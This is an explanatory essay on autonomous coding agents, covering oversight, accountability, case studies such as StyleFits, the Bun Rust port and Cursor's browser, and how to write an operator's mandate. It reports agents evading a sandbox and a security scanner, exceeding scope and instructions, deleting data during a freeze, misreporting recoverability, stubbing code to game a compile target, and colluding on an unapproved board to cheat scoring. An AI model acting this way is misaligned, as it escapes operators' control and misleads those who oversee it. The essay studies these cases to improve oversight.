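# When an AI agent builds the software: review, oversight and responsibility

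## What software agents are and how far they act on their own initiative

In current usage, a software agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The tools let it read files, run commands, search the web and call other programs, so it can plan, act, check the result and continue without a person at each step. Older agents date back to the 1990s, but most of them followed if-then rules written by programmers. Writing software is one of the main uses of the new kind. OpenAI offers an agent called Codex, Anthropic offers Claude Code, and GitHub, which hosts shared code, includes one in Copilot. The person or organisation that sets an agent to work is its operator, and the company that supplies the model or the agent tool is its provider.

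People had begun to give up reading their own code before agents could work alone for long. On 2 February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X. He described what he wanted, accepted every change the model proposed and no longer looked at the edits, which he thought tolerable for throwaway weekend projects. The term soon came to cover almost any software made by describing it to a model. Karpathy's narrower sense is the useful one because it identifies code that runs although nobody has read it. A vibe coder still types each request, whereas an agent can work without most of them.

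### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's Codex. Codex puts the user's request into a prompt, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on what the agent has permission to do. The model responds with text, which is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a particular command. The model cannot run anything itself, so the ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

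In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model first requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and returns the contents, the model uses them to make its next request, and eventually it reports that it has added the diagram. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar sequence for the instruction "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again, without the user specifying any of these steps.

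A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is usually the changed code on the machine rather than the closing message. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when the model judges that it has finished the task or needs more information. An operator who reads only the closing message is relying on the agent's own summary of its work.

Operators can limit an agent in two ways. They can write an instruction into the prompt, which influences what the model proposes, or they can set the harness to refuse certain actions, which applies whatever the model proposes, as long as the barrier is sound and covers the tool being used. Coverage is often partial. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that this applies only to Codex's own command tool. Other tools that users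 connect have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks the user before file edits and commands. In recent versions, though, interactive sessions start in an automatic mode, where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long job the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions given at the start may be lost, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads at the start of each session. Users can reverse Claude Code's file edits because it saves a copy of each file before editing it, but these copies don't cover changes to remote databases or deployments.

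### From a request to a running service

Suppose a bookshop wants a button on its website that lets customers cancel an order. The shop's code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every past version. A programmer or an agent starts a branch, a separate line of work, and commits changes to it, which records each step in the history. The next step is a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, reviewers can read the changed lines and comment on them while automated checks run tests and scan for known faults. Once the required reviews and checks are complete, someone merges the pull request.

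Customers still see the old website until the team deploys the new version, which means putting it onto the computers that serve the site. GitHub lets a team trigger deployment automatically whenever new code reaches the main branch. A careful team deploys first to staging, a private copy of the system where it can try the change before users see it, and then to production, the live system. The button is now part of a service, something that keeps running and that other people or programs use. A service is one kind of artefact, which is anything durable an agent makes, including code, packages, databases, websites and scheduled jobs.

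A team can stop a bad change at each stage. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, one of whom must approve a deployment before it proceeds. The team can also bar whoever started the deployment from approving it, delay it by up to 30 days, and withhold passwords and access keys until a reviewer approves it. When GitHub's agent changes code, automated workflows do not run on the change until a person allows them to, because these workflows can have access to secrets.

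All of these gates are settings that can be off. By default, administrators can bypass the deployment rules. Operators can let workflows run on the agent's changes without human intervention. If a team restricts deployment to protected branches but has never defined any protection rules, every branch can deploy. More importantly, the gates cover only the repositories and systems where somebody set them up. An agent that has the credentials for an account with a platform (a company that provides hosting, payment or code storage) may be able to put a new program on the internet without a pull request or a staging copy.

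### Four degrees of initiative

People say "the agent built it" about cases that differ widely in how much of the decision to build came from the operator. Four degrees are worth distinguishing.

At the first degree, the operator specifies the product. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an arrangement in which a person assigns the agent an issue, a written description of a fault or a wanted feature. The agent then works on one branch of one repository, opens at most one pull request for the task, and stops after 59 minutes even if it has not finished. Operators can also have the agent start automatically, on a schedule or in response to an event, but someone has still written down what it is to do.

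At the second degree, the operator gives only a goal and the agent chooses the product. In Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business*, the agent was told to create a viral app and chose a styling service called StyleFits.

At the third degree, the agent builds something unrequested as a means to its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an account of the company's internal use of a model for very long tasks, describes a small example. To reach a command-line tool, the model launched a temporary second Codex session inside its own, with a permissive setting it did not need. Agents also routinely write test scripts and helper files that nobody mentioned. These do little harm if they are deleted afterwards or appear in the pull request, where someone can see them. Unrequested additions cause problems when they last and people come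 to depend on them.

In an invented case, a clinic with 4,000 patients tells its agent to cut missed appointments from 12% to 8%. Over a weekend, the agent builds and deploys a text-message reminder service that nobody requested. Three weeks later, a misconfigured database exposes 1,900 phone numbers. Each step uses only abilities that current agents have.

The clinic wanted fewer missed appointments and did not ask for software, whereas Listen Labs wanted an app but did not specify which one. A target arguably permits any sensible means of reaching it, and reminders are a very sensible means of reducing missed appointments. This argument has some force where the operator has never set out a mandate stating what the agent may build, spend and change, and when it must ask first. It is a much weaker defence of deploying, without telling anyone, a service that handles patients' phone numbers.

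At the fourth degree, the agent builds something it was told not to build. OpenAI reports that it instructed the same long-running model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The model was working on a public benchmark whose rules called for submitting results as a pull request on GitHub. It followed the benchmark's instructions, got around the sandbox and opened a public pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

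An older, better-known case is harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software from descriptions, deleted a user's database during a freeze meant to prevent all changes. TechTarget dates the serious trouble to 17 July, when the user, Jason Lemkin, complained of fake data and fake reports. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin said that the agent had also created 4,000 fictional users, and that he had told the agent 11 times in capital letters not to do it. The report takes "it" to mean changing the code, but Lemkin's words could equally refer to creating the fictional users. This is a clear case of an agent building something forbidden only if he meant the users.

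The evidence consists largely of one user's posts and screenshots. The agent said in the chat that it had "panicked", but that is also generated text and establishes very little about the cause. The agent had also incorrectly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

### Why unrequested and forbidden work is hard to oversee

A reviewer compares what someone made with what someone wanted. This is straightforward for the bookshop's button. Listen Labs at least expected an app and knew to look at whatever appeared. Nobody at the clinic is expecting a reminder service, so nobody has the job of reviewing it, testing it or watching its database. Staff wouldn't notice a problem from the clinic's own measure of success either, because a fall in missed appointments would look like good news.

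Approving actions one at a time does not solve this, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to an outcome that no one would have approved. Creating a database and sending a test message are both ordinary actions for a coding agent. OpenAI makes the same point with a case in which its model, blocked by a security scanner, disguised a credential so that the scanner would no longer recognise it. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. They missed some that OpenAI judged to be of low severity, including the unrequested second Codex session.

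When an agent builds something against orders, the simplest form of control, telling it not to, has already failed. An order in a prompt is one piece of text among others, and in the benchmark case some of the other text suggested doing the opposite. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, though further training improved this. The technical barrier failed too, when the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox. Earlier models had given up, so a barrier that stopped last year's agent may not stop its successor.

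It is unclear how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and publishes no rates. In July 2026 it said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, which is mildly reassuring about that one deployment.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Once the phone numbers have leaked, people will ask who answers for the clinic's reminder service. They may be asking who is morally responsible, meaning who can rightly be blamed for what happened or held to a duty to repair it. That depends on things like what the clinic's staff knew and what they could have prevented. (Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm has occurred and nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame.) Or they may be asking who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to pay for the harm or put it right. Someone can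 have one without the other. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything blameworthy.

The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which the political scientist Mark Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. The consequences range from bad publicity to fines and civil remedies. Accountability overlaps with liability when the consequences are civil remedies.

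Bovens argues that without the last element, the possibility of consequences, an actor is merely providing information, although the forum need not impose them. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. He also argues that transparency is not enough. If the clinic published every log its agent produced, it would still not be accountable in his sense until a particular forum could question it about the logs and judge its answers.

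AI scholars have widely adopted this definition, and *No One to Blame* (2026) applies it to agents. However, not all of them use the same terms. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), for instance, uses "responsibility" for obligations that someone has defined in advance, which is closer to duty than to blame.

In the clinic's case, the agent itself does not seem to qualify as the actor, because it cannot be sanctioned. It can produce explanations on request, and Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". But *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss anything with it, let alone sanction it. A regulator can fine the clinic or order it to close the service, but it has no comparable way to sanction a language model. The candidates are therefore people and organisations, including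 the clinic as operator, the provider of the agent and perhaps the platform that hosted the database.

Accountability also requires deciding who belongs in the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) combines Bovens's definition with the moral idea of blame and concludes that people who have been harmed, or their representatives, deserve a place in it. In the clinic's case, those are the people whose 1,900 phone numbers leaked. Most of them would not have known that an agent had built the service texting them.

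## What agents have built so far and who decided what

"The agent built it" can describe very different divisions of labour. Six questions help to separate them: who set the goal, who chose the product, who supplied the accounts and the money, who wrote the code, who deployed it, and who could have stopped it. When a programmer makes a website on her own, she is the answer to all six, but when an agent is involved, the answers usually differ from one question to the next.

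In the invented case, the clinic set the goal and owned the accounts, and the agent did the rest. The clinic could have shut down the reminder service on any day of those three weeks if anyone there had known about it. In the real cases, people and agents divided the work differently.

### The zero-person business

Listen Labs sells customer interviews that an AI conducts. An intern called Veer gave the company's agent a one-sentence instruction, which named it a "founder-agent" with the goal "to create a viral app, using Listen Labs interviews". The company added one constraint, that the app should use the new image models. So people chose the type of product, the research method and the technology. The agent ran 2,000 interviews over two weeks to decide everything else about the product.

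The agent began by asking 200 people which everyday frustrations they would pay to fix, and found about ten that kept coming up. It used subagents (further agents that it started for parts of the work) to produce ten product concepts for each, then tested all 100 in parallel interviews. Commuting, chores, scheduling and meals annoyed people, but not badly enough. Debt and job worries were painful, but people didn't believe an app could solve them. That left self-presentation (how people look and what they wear), which troubled 18-to-25-year-olds in particular. Listen Labs describes it as the top problem the agent could solve with image models, so the company's constraint partly determined the choice.

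The agent's first live product, LooksMax, scored a user's looks from a photograph and suggested colours to wear. Testers gave it a net promoter score of -38 (the percentage who would recommend it minus the percentage who would warn others off it). Of the testers, 57% had expected to see new outfits on their own photo, 75% hesitated or refused to pay the $1 fee, and 96% saw no credible sign that the app would protect their privacy. The name put off 72%, and 78% called a numerical attractiveness score actively harmful. Listen Labs does not say how many people took part in these rounds.

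The agent then dropped the score and turned the app into StyleFits, which recommends outfits, haircuts and colours. At first it charged $5 for eight reports, but testers compared this with asking ChatGPT for free, so it cut the price to $3 and made the first report free. Interest rose to 88%, and the number of people refusing to upload a photo fell by 67%. The agent added shopping links because 54% of users wanted them. In the last week it tested advertising messages, generated the pictures and launched ads through Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

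Listen Labs does not mention anyone on its staff considering, before testers saw the app, whether it was a good idea to rate young people's faces. The interviews revealed the problem because testers objected, but this kind of feedback works only for harms that customers can see. The clinic's patients might have praised their reminders in every interview even though the database was unsecured.

StyleFits attracted more than 400 paying users. It took in $1,293 and spent $2,000 on advertising, or at most $3.23 in revenue and $5.00 in advertising per customer. It lost roughly $1.77 per customer before paying for hosting, interviews or the 163.2 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that the agent used. Revenue per customer is close to the price of one $3 bundle, so most customers probably bought once. Listen Labs says the business is not profitable.

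People still did several jobs. Meta requires a selfie and an identity document to open an advertising account, and the agent could supply neither. It also could not paste in the live keys for Stripe, which handles payments, and Supabase, which hosts databases. Whenever the agent needed a person, it wrote a task and someone on the team carried it out. That person could have asked what the app was for, although someone working through a list of chores may not think to ask. Some cloud companies now let agents open their own accounts, which removes one of these opportunities to ask.

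The agent also forgot some of its research findings. An early study suggested that people would need to trust the product before paying for it, but the agent built LooksMax without acting on this and rediscovered it several studies later. Listen Labs thinks a human researcher would have applied the finding to later work.

Listen Labs concludes that agents need constant feedback from real customers, which is what it sells. Microsoft uses its interviews, according to VentureBeat. An earlier profile in Fortune described the company's work on an agent that would form hypotheses, test them and go to market. These commercial interests don't make the figures false, and a company inventing a success would be unlikely to report a loss. But Listen Labs did not run the same agent without interviews, so we can't tell from the experiment how much they helped.

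In a similar attempt, the journalist Evan Ratliff created a start-up that AI agents ran from day to day. He told Scientific American that he wanted the agents to build something they knew about, so he chose a product related to AI agents. Here too, a person had narrowed the choice before the agents began. Ratliff also had an agent supervise a human intern, which he said went poorly.

### The port of Bun

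In Jarred Sumner's project, the agents had almost no say in what to build. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and is downloaded over 22 million times a month. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused leaks and crashes for years. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run, so Sumner wanted the same program rewritten in Rust.

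Moving Bun to Rust meant translating 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days in May and would have cost around $165,000 at the model's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He discloses at the top that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and that he used a pre-release Anthropic model for much of the work.

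Sumner made the large decisions himself. He chose to convert everything at once, keep the old code's structure, and judge the result by Bun's existing tests, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. He spent about three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's model, how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then he ran about 50 workflows, loops that assigned work to agents. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.

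About two minutes into the full run, some agents were interfering with others by using commands that set aside or threw away uncommitted work in a shared folder. Sumner changed the workflow to forbid those commands. Later he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, or translate without errors into a form a computer can run. They replaced the functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins that did. He changed the instructions again, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

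The stand-ins resemble a smaller version of the clinic's case, because the agents met the stated target in a way that nobody wanted. But Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems and correcting the loops that produced them.

When the tests passed on all six platforms that Bun supports, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the change, which added 1,009,272 lines. He had read a lot of the code side by side with the original, but nobody could have read all of it in the time available.

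Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to this. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that let so many bugs through in the old code would be good enough to catch the faults in a million new lines. The question is fair, though he has an interest in the matter, because Bun was a prominent user of Zig and once donated to the foundation behind it. He also calls the new code unreviewed, which overlooks the reviewing agents and Sumner's own reading.

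Part of the answer is that a port has a narrow aim, which is to make the new program do what the old one did. The old tests are well suited to checking that, and Rust's compiler checks for many of the memory faults the tests had missed. Neither check catches everything. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its guarantees. Sumner also lists 19 known regressions, things that used to work and stopped working, and says the team has fixed them all.

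One of them came from an assertion, a check that some condition holds, that looked the same in both languages. In Zig, the code inside the assertion always runs, but release builds omit the Rust version that the agents used, along with everything inside it. This assertion contained a step that Bun's development server needed, so the step ran in debugging builds but was missing from the release builds meant for users.

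The port went into wide use regardless. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on it since a version released on 17 June. The developer and blogger Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code (Willison, 2026). The port's first stable release, Bun 1.4, followed on 20 August (Willison, 2026).

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI agents in it, set its agents a much looser task. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, wanted to find out how many agents could work on one project, and he chose a web browser. Published standards describe in detail what a browser must do, and anyone can see on the screen whether a page looks right. He told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that the browser, which he called FastRender, was meant to test the harness and that Cursor never intended people to use it.

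Lin first gave all agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. He reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they held on to the file or forgot to release it. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin then divided the roles. Planning agents studied the code and created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The system ran for almost a week, with about 2,000 agents at its peak, and wrote over a million lines of code.

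Lin told Willison that once he had given the agents their instruction, he could only stop the run, not steer it. The agents therefore made many decisions themselves, including the choice of almost all the outside software the browser relied on. They added Taffy, a page layout library, even though layout is a large part of what a browser engine does and Lin had wanted an engine written from scratch. Lin accepted some of the blame because he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. One agent added QuickJS, a ready-made program for running JavaScript, rather than wait for the agents that were writing their own. Another disabled JavaScript while that work was unfinished.

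Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced the browser with the words "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor". He said it had three million lines of code, an engine written from scratch and its own system for running JavaScript, according to The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. When Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison about a week later, it loaded Wikipedia and CNN somewhat slowly, with JavaScript still turned off. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, counts 3.16 million lines, but that total includes other people's code, test material and the agents' scratch files.

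Engineers who looked at the code were mostly unimpressed with its design. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the open-source browser engine Servo, called it "a tangle of spaghetti" and said it could never support a real web engine. Software Improvement Group, a company that measures code quality, gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which Buntz reports is in the bottom 5% of systems the company has compared. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told The Register it was impressive that the browser worked at all, but it was not a good engine.

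Terzian, writing on a forum as polyglotfacto, gave an example in which the agents had written that certain animation callbacks run on their own schedule rather than as normal tasks. He pointed out that under the web standard, updating the screen is a task like any other, followed by the same housekeeping. Lin had put copies of the standards in the repository, and the agents cited them in their code comments. Terzian thinks turning a standard into a design takes human judgement. He would have people decide the structure at every level and use agents for variations on patterns that an expert has approved, with a human reviewer in place of Cursor's judge agent.

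One experiment cannot establish his further claim that unsupervised AI cannot write a browser or any other complex software. Lin used models from late 2025, let them commit small errors to keep up the pace, and had no way to correct their course. The result does count against this way of organising the work, as does a rival attempt soon afterwards. Over three days, a developer known as embedding-shapes directed a single agent, which wrote a browser in 20,000 lines without any third-party Rust libraries. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tried it on his own website and found it really impressive. Nobody has run the same tests on both browsers, so the comparison is loose.

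### Things that nobody asked for

In these projects, most unrequested work was small and stayed inside the code. For example, the agent that added QuickJS had a sensible reason to do so and, according to Lin, expected someone to remove it once the proper engine was ready. For other additions, it is hard to tell whether anyone requested them. Lin reports that another Cursor agent, working on an upcoming product, made video rendering 25 times faster and also added smooth zooming and panning, but he does not say whether anyone had asked for the zooming. Cursor merged the code, so somebody presumably liked it, but that does not show that anyone had requested it.

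By far the largest documented case comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 the company tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had used a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

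One agent started the board to ask for help with a task that an error in the test had made impossible. More than 50 others joined within a few hours. The agents came to use it mainly to share ways of cheating the test's automatic scoring and to assign work to one another. They also agreed on words for claiming shared equipment, vetoing a step or telling others to stop. The board was a service and, like the clinic's reminders, a means to the assigned task. But OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, while the clinic had given no instructions about software.

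In the clinic's case, an agent offers the public a service without its operator's knowledge, and none of these cases quite matches that. The message board comes closest because nobody had approved it, but it served other agents rather than the public. StyleFits dealt with the public, but Listen Labs was expecting an app.

| | StyleFits | Bun in Rust | Cursor's browser | Message board | Clinic (invented) |
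|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | An intern at Listen Labs | Sumner | Lin | OpenAI set the test tasks; no one asked for a board | The clinic |
| Who chose the product? | The agent, within limits set by people | Sumner | Lin chose a browser; agents chose many of its parts | The agents | The agent |
| Who supplied accounts and money? | Listen Labs | Presumably Anthropic, Bun's owner | Cursor | OpenAI supplied the computing | The clinic |
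| Who wrote the code? | The agent | Agents, up to 64 at once | Agents, about 2,000 at the peak | The agents | The agent |
| Who deployed it? | The agent, after staff pasted in live keys | Sumner merged it; the Bun team released it | Nobody; Cursor published the code | The agents | The agent |
| Who could stop it? | Listen Labs | Sumner, who could also steer | Lin, who could not steer | OpenAI | The clinic, had it known |

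Agents wrote the code in every column, but the cases differ in the choice of product. Sumner knew exactly what he would get and could compare it with the original line by line, while Lin knew he would get some kind of browser and learned afterwards which libraries it contained.

### How much outsiders could check

People with a stake in the outcome wrote the main account of every real case in the table except the message board. Anyone can look at the StyleFits app, but Listen Labs is the only source for its sales, the interviews, and the division of work between agent and staff.

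Criticism of Cursor and Bun is so specific because both published their code. Terzian could point to a particular passage, and Willison could look for Rust in a program he already had. Outsiders are less able to check how the work went. They have to rely on Lin's statement that he never steered a run and Sumner's that he spent three hours on preparation, although Lin did show Willison the harness in operation. An outsider would need the instructions and session records to establish who decided what the agents made.

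Wijk and colleagues had records of that kind. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where marked. They did not examine OpenAI's own report or its plans for preventing a repeat. Their account is much better evidence than a company's blog post, though OpenAI still decided what to let them see.

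Some owners say that agents run their small businesses alone. One blog post describes a website that sells marketing guides and audits for 9 to 49 Australian dollars without human involvement. The claim is unverified, and in context it covers only the delivery of orders. The project also has fixed rules, including bans on spending money and sending unsolicited messages, but the post doesn't state who made them.

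## Deciding what an agent may build without asking

A mandate is the operator's written limits on its agent, and it begins with fixed rules such as the marketing website's bans on spending and unsolicited messages. The clinic gave its agent only a target, so when the phone numbers leaked, nobody could point to a rule the agent had broken.

### What goes into a mandate

In the mandate, the operator should write down what a numerical target is for and which ways of reaching it are unacceptable. An agent could cut the clinic's missed appointments from 12% to 8% by refusing to book anyone who had missed one before, and some of those patients may be the ones who most need care. It also helps to let the agent report that it found no acceptable way to reach 8%. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that some agents with impossible tasks have looked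 for ways to cheat, and being allowed to report failure gives an agent an alternative.

Rules on what the agent may make should also distinguish between a report, a draft change on a branch, a temporary script and something that keeps running. "Code" is too broad a category, because it covers both a script that counts appointments and a service that texts patients.

The clause on data should specify which records the agent may use and what it may do with them. For example, an agent could be allowed to read appointment times but not to copy phone numbers into a new database. Spending needs a cap, preferably one that a bank or platform enforces.

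Operators are most likely to forget the other people an agent's actions may affect. Tuquero describes a man who told his AI assistant to book him a gym class in August 2026. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, removed another person from the waiting list and moved its user up a place. Hardly anyone would think to write "do not remove other people from the waiting list" in a request for a gym class. A general clause that the agent may change only the user's bookings would have covered the removal.

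The mandate should then list what the agent must ask about, name the person who answers, and specify what happens if no answer comes. It also needs an end date or an event that ends it. The end has to apply to anything the agent has built as well as to the agent itself, because a scheduled job keeps running after the session that created it has closed.

### Sorting actions

Nobody can list every action in advance, so the operator needs a way to sort the ones that the list leaves out. Three properties matter most: whether the operator can undo the effect, whether it reaches people outside the organisation, and whether anything remains when the task is over. The clinic might sort its agent's possible actions like this:

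| Action | Can the clinic undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | Does anything remain? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count missed appointments by weekday in a copy of the records | Yes | No | No | Go ahead |
| Write reminder code on a branch | Yes | No | Yes, until someone deletes it | Go ahead and list it |
| Send one test message to a patient | No | Yes | No | Ask |
| Copy phone numbers into a new online database | Only until someone else copies them | Yes, it puts patients' data at risk | Yes | Ask |
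| Start a daily job that texts patients | The job, but not the messages | Yes | Yes | Ask |

The agent should ask whenever an effect is hard to undo or reaches an outsider. If the only concern is that a stored file will remain, the agent can put it on a list with a deletion date instead of asking. Anything that keeps running needs a person to look after it, so the agent should ask before building it, even if only the clinic's staff will use it.

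Reversibility is easy to misjudge because undoing a command may not undo its effect. The clinic can delete a database in seconds, but a stranger who has already downloaded the numbers will still have them. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks changes that the agent can reverse by itself above changes that the user would have to reverse. It also recommends backing up data before an irreversible step, trying the step in a dry run, and recording how to reverse what the agent has done.

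The sorting also has to apply to the finished product, because steps that each pass on their own can add up to a reminder service. The agent should ask the three questions again about the whole product before it lets anything run unattended.

### A mandate for the clinic's agent

The clinic could have fitted its mandate on half a page:

- Purpose: find out why patients miss appointments and propose ways to reduce the rate from 12% to 8%. Do not make it harder for anyone to book. If you find no acceptable way, report that.
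- What you may make: written reports, and draft code in the test repository. You may use temporary scripts if you delete them before you finish. Ask before you make anything else.
- Data: use the copy of the appointment records that we have given you, which has no names or phone numbers. Do not copy it anywhere.
- Money: spend up to $200 on computing. Buy nothing else and open no accounts.
- People: do not contact anyone outside the clinic or change anyone's appointment.
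- Asking: write to the practice manager. Describe what will exist if she agrees, whom it will reach and how to undo it. If she does not reply, wait, and continue with work that needs no permission.
- End: your authority ends at 9 a.m. on Monday. Before then, list everything you have made, and switch off and delete anything that we have not approved.

The purpose clause would not have caught the reminder service, since reminders serve the purpose well. The spending clause probably would not have caught it either. If a text costs five cents, one reminder to each of 1,900 patients costs $95, well within the cap.

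The clause on what the agent may make would have applied first. A live database is neither a report nor draft code, so the agent would have had to ask on Saturday, before any patient data was in it. The data clause would have stopped the agent from loading the phone numbers, and the clause on people would have stopped the first message. If all three had failed, the final clause would have required the agent to delete the database on Monday morning, almost three weeks before the leak. If that clause had ended only the messages, the numbers would have stayed online.

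The most important words in the draft are "ask before you make anything else". They limit the agent to a list of permitted things, so the clinic doesn't have to foresee everything it might build. Nobody there had thought of a reminder service, so a list of forbidden things would have left it out.

One reasonable objection to such a closed list is that people use agents partly for ideas they have not considered themselves, and reminders were a good idea. But the mandate forbids only building the service without permission. The agent could still have written the code and proposed it. The practice manager would have found the proposal on Monday and might have asked where the phone numbers would be kept. Waiting for her would have delayed the reminders by about two days.

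All of these clauses are still only instructions in a prompt, and OpenAI's model disobeyed such instructions when it opened a public pull request. The clinic can help enforce most of them, but not the purpose clause, with technical limits set through the harness and its accounts. An agent that has only a copy of the records without phone numbers cannot leak phone numbers from that copy, and an agent without credentials for a messaging platform will have trouble texting anyone.

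### What OpenAI tells its models

AI companies also train their models on general rules about scope, which matter most when an operator has written none of its own. Anthropic guides its models' behaviour with a written constitution, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and OpenAI has the Model Spec.

OpenAI added two rules for agents to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). First, an agent may act only within a scope that it and the user have agreed on, explicitly or implicitly, much as a contract defines a consultant's job. Second, it should keep side effects small, prefer steps it can reverse, and disclose any that it can't reverse.

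Under the October 2025 edition, an agent's scope covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and the points at which it must pause. The agent must stay within the scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would give much better results, the agent should tell the user and ask. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. The agent needs explicit authorisation for activities such as acquiring resources and starting further agents, and any agents it starts must work under the same scope.

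OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time, the maximum cost and any limits on particular tools, plus a space for free text. Software can check fields like these, but the reminder service could have satisfied all of them by using permitted tools before the deadline and under budget. The restrictions that would have mattered to the clinic, on contacting patients and on leaving things running, would probably have been in the free text, where enforcement depends on the model.

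Under the 2025 text, the model should consider the user's long-term goals, but it must not pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. In OpenAI's example, if a user is having difficulties with a colleague or friend, the model may suggest how to approach that person but may never contact them on its own initiative. Similarly, reducing missed appointments does not logically require texting anyone, so by this standard the clinic's agent was wrong to launch the service even though the clinic had written no mandate.

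The word "implicitly" leaves some room for argument, though. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The layout of a report is clearly a detail and setting up a service for 1,900 people clearly isn't, but many tasks fall between the two. If the operator writes nothing down, the model has to decide which of those tasks count as details.

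OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the changes as clearer guidance on authorisation, explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and a move of the rule on side effects to "user level". In the 2025 edition that rule was at root level, where neither users nor developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) could override it. User-level rules were defaults that either could explicitly set aside. If the levels still work that way, an operator can now tell the model to give less weight to side effects, and so can the company that sold the operator the product. A clinic that buys an agent from such a company has good reason to ask which defaults the company has changed.

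The new edition still holds the model strictly to agreed limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from it. In one, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking a business trip to London, and it may never exceed either, even for the user's benefit. In another, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In a third, the model may pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking, but a question about bank details can still require it to stop.

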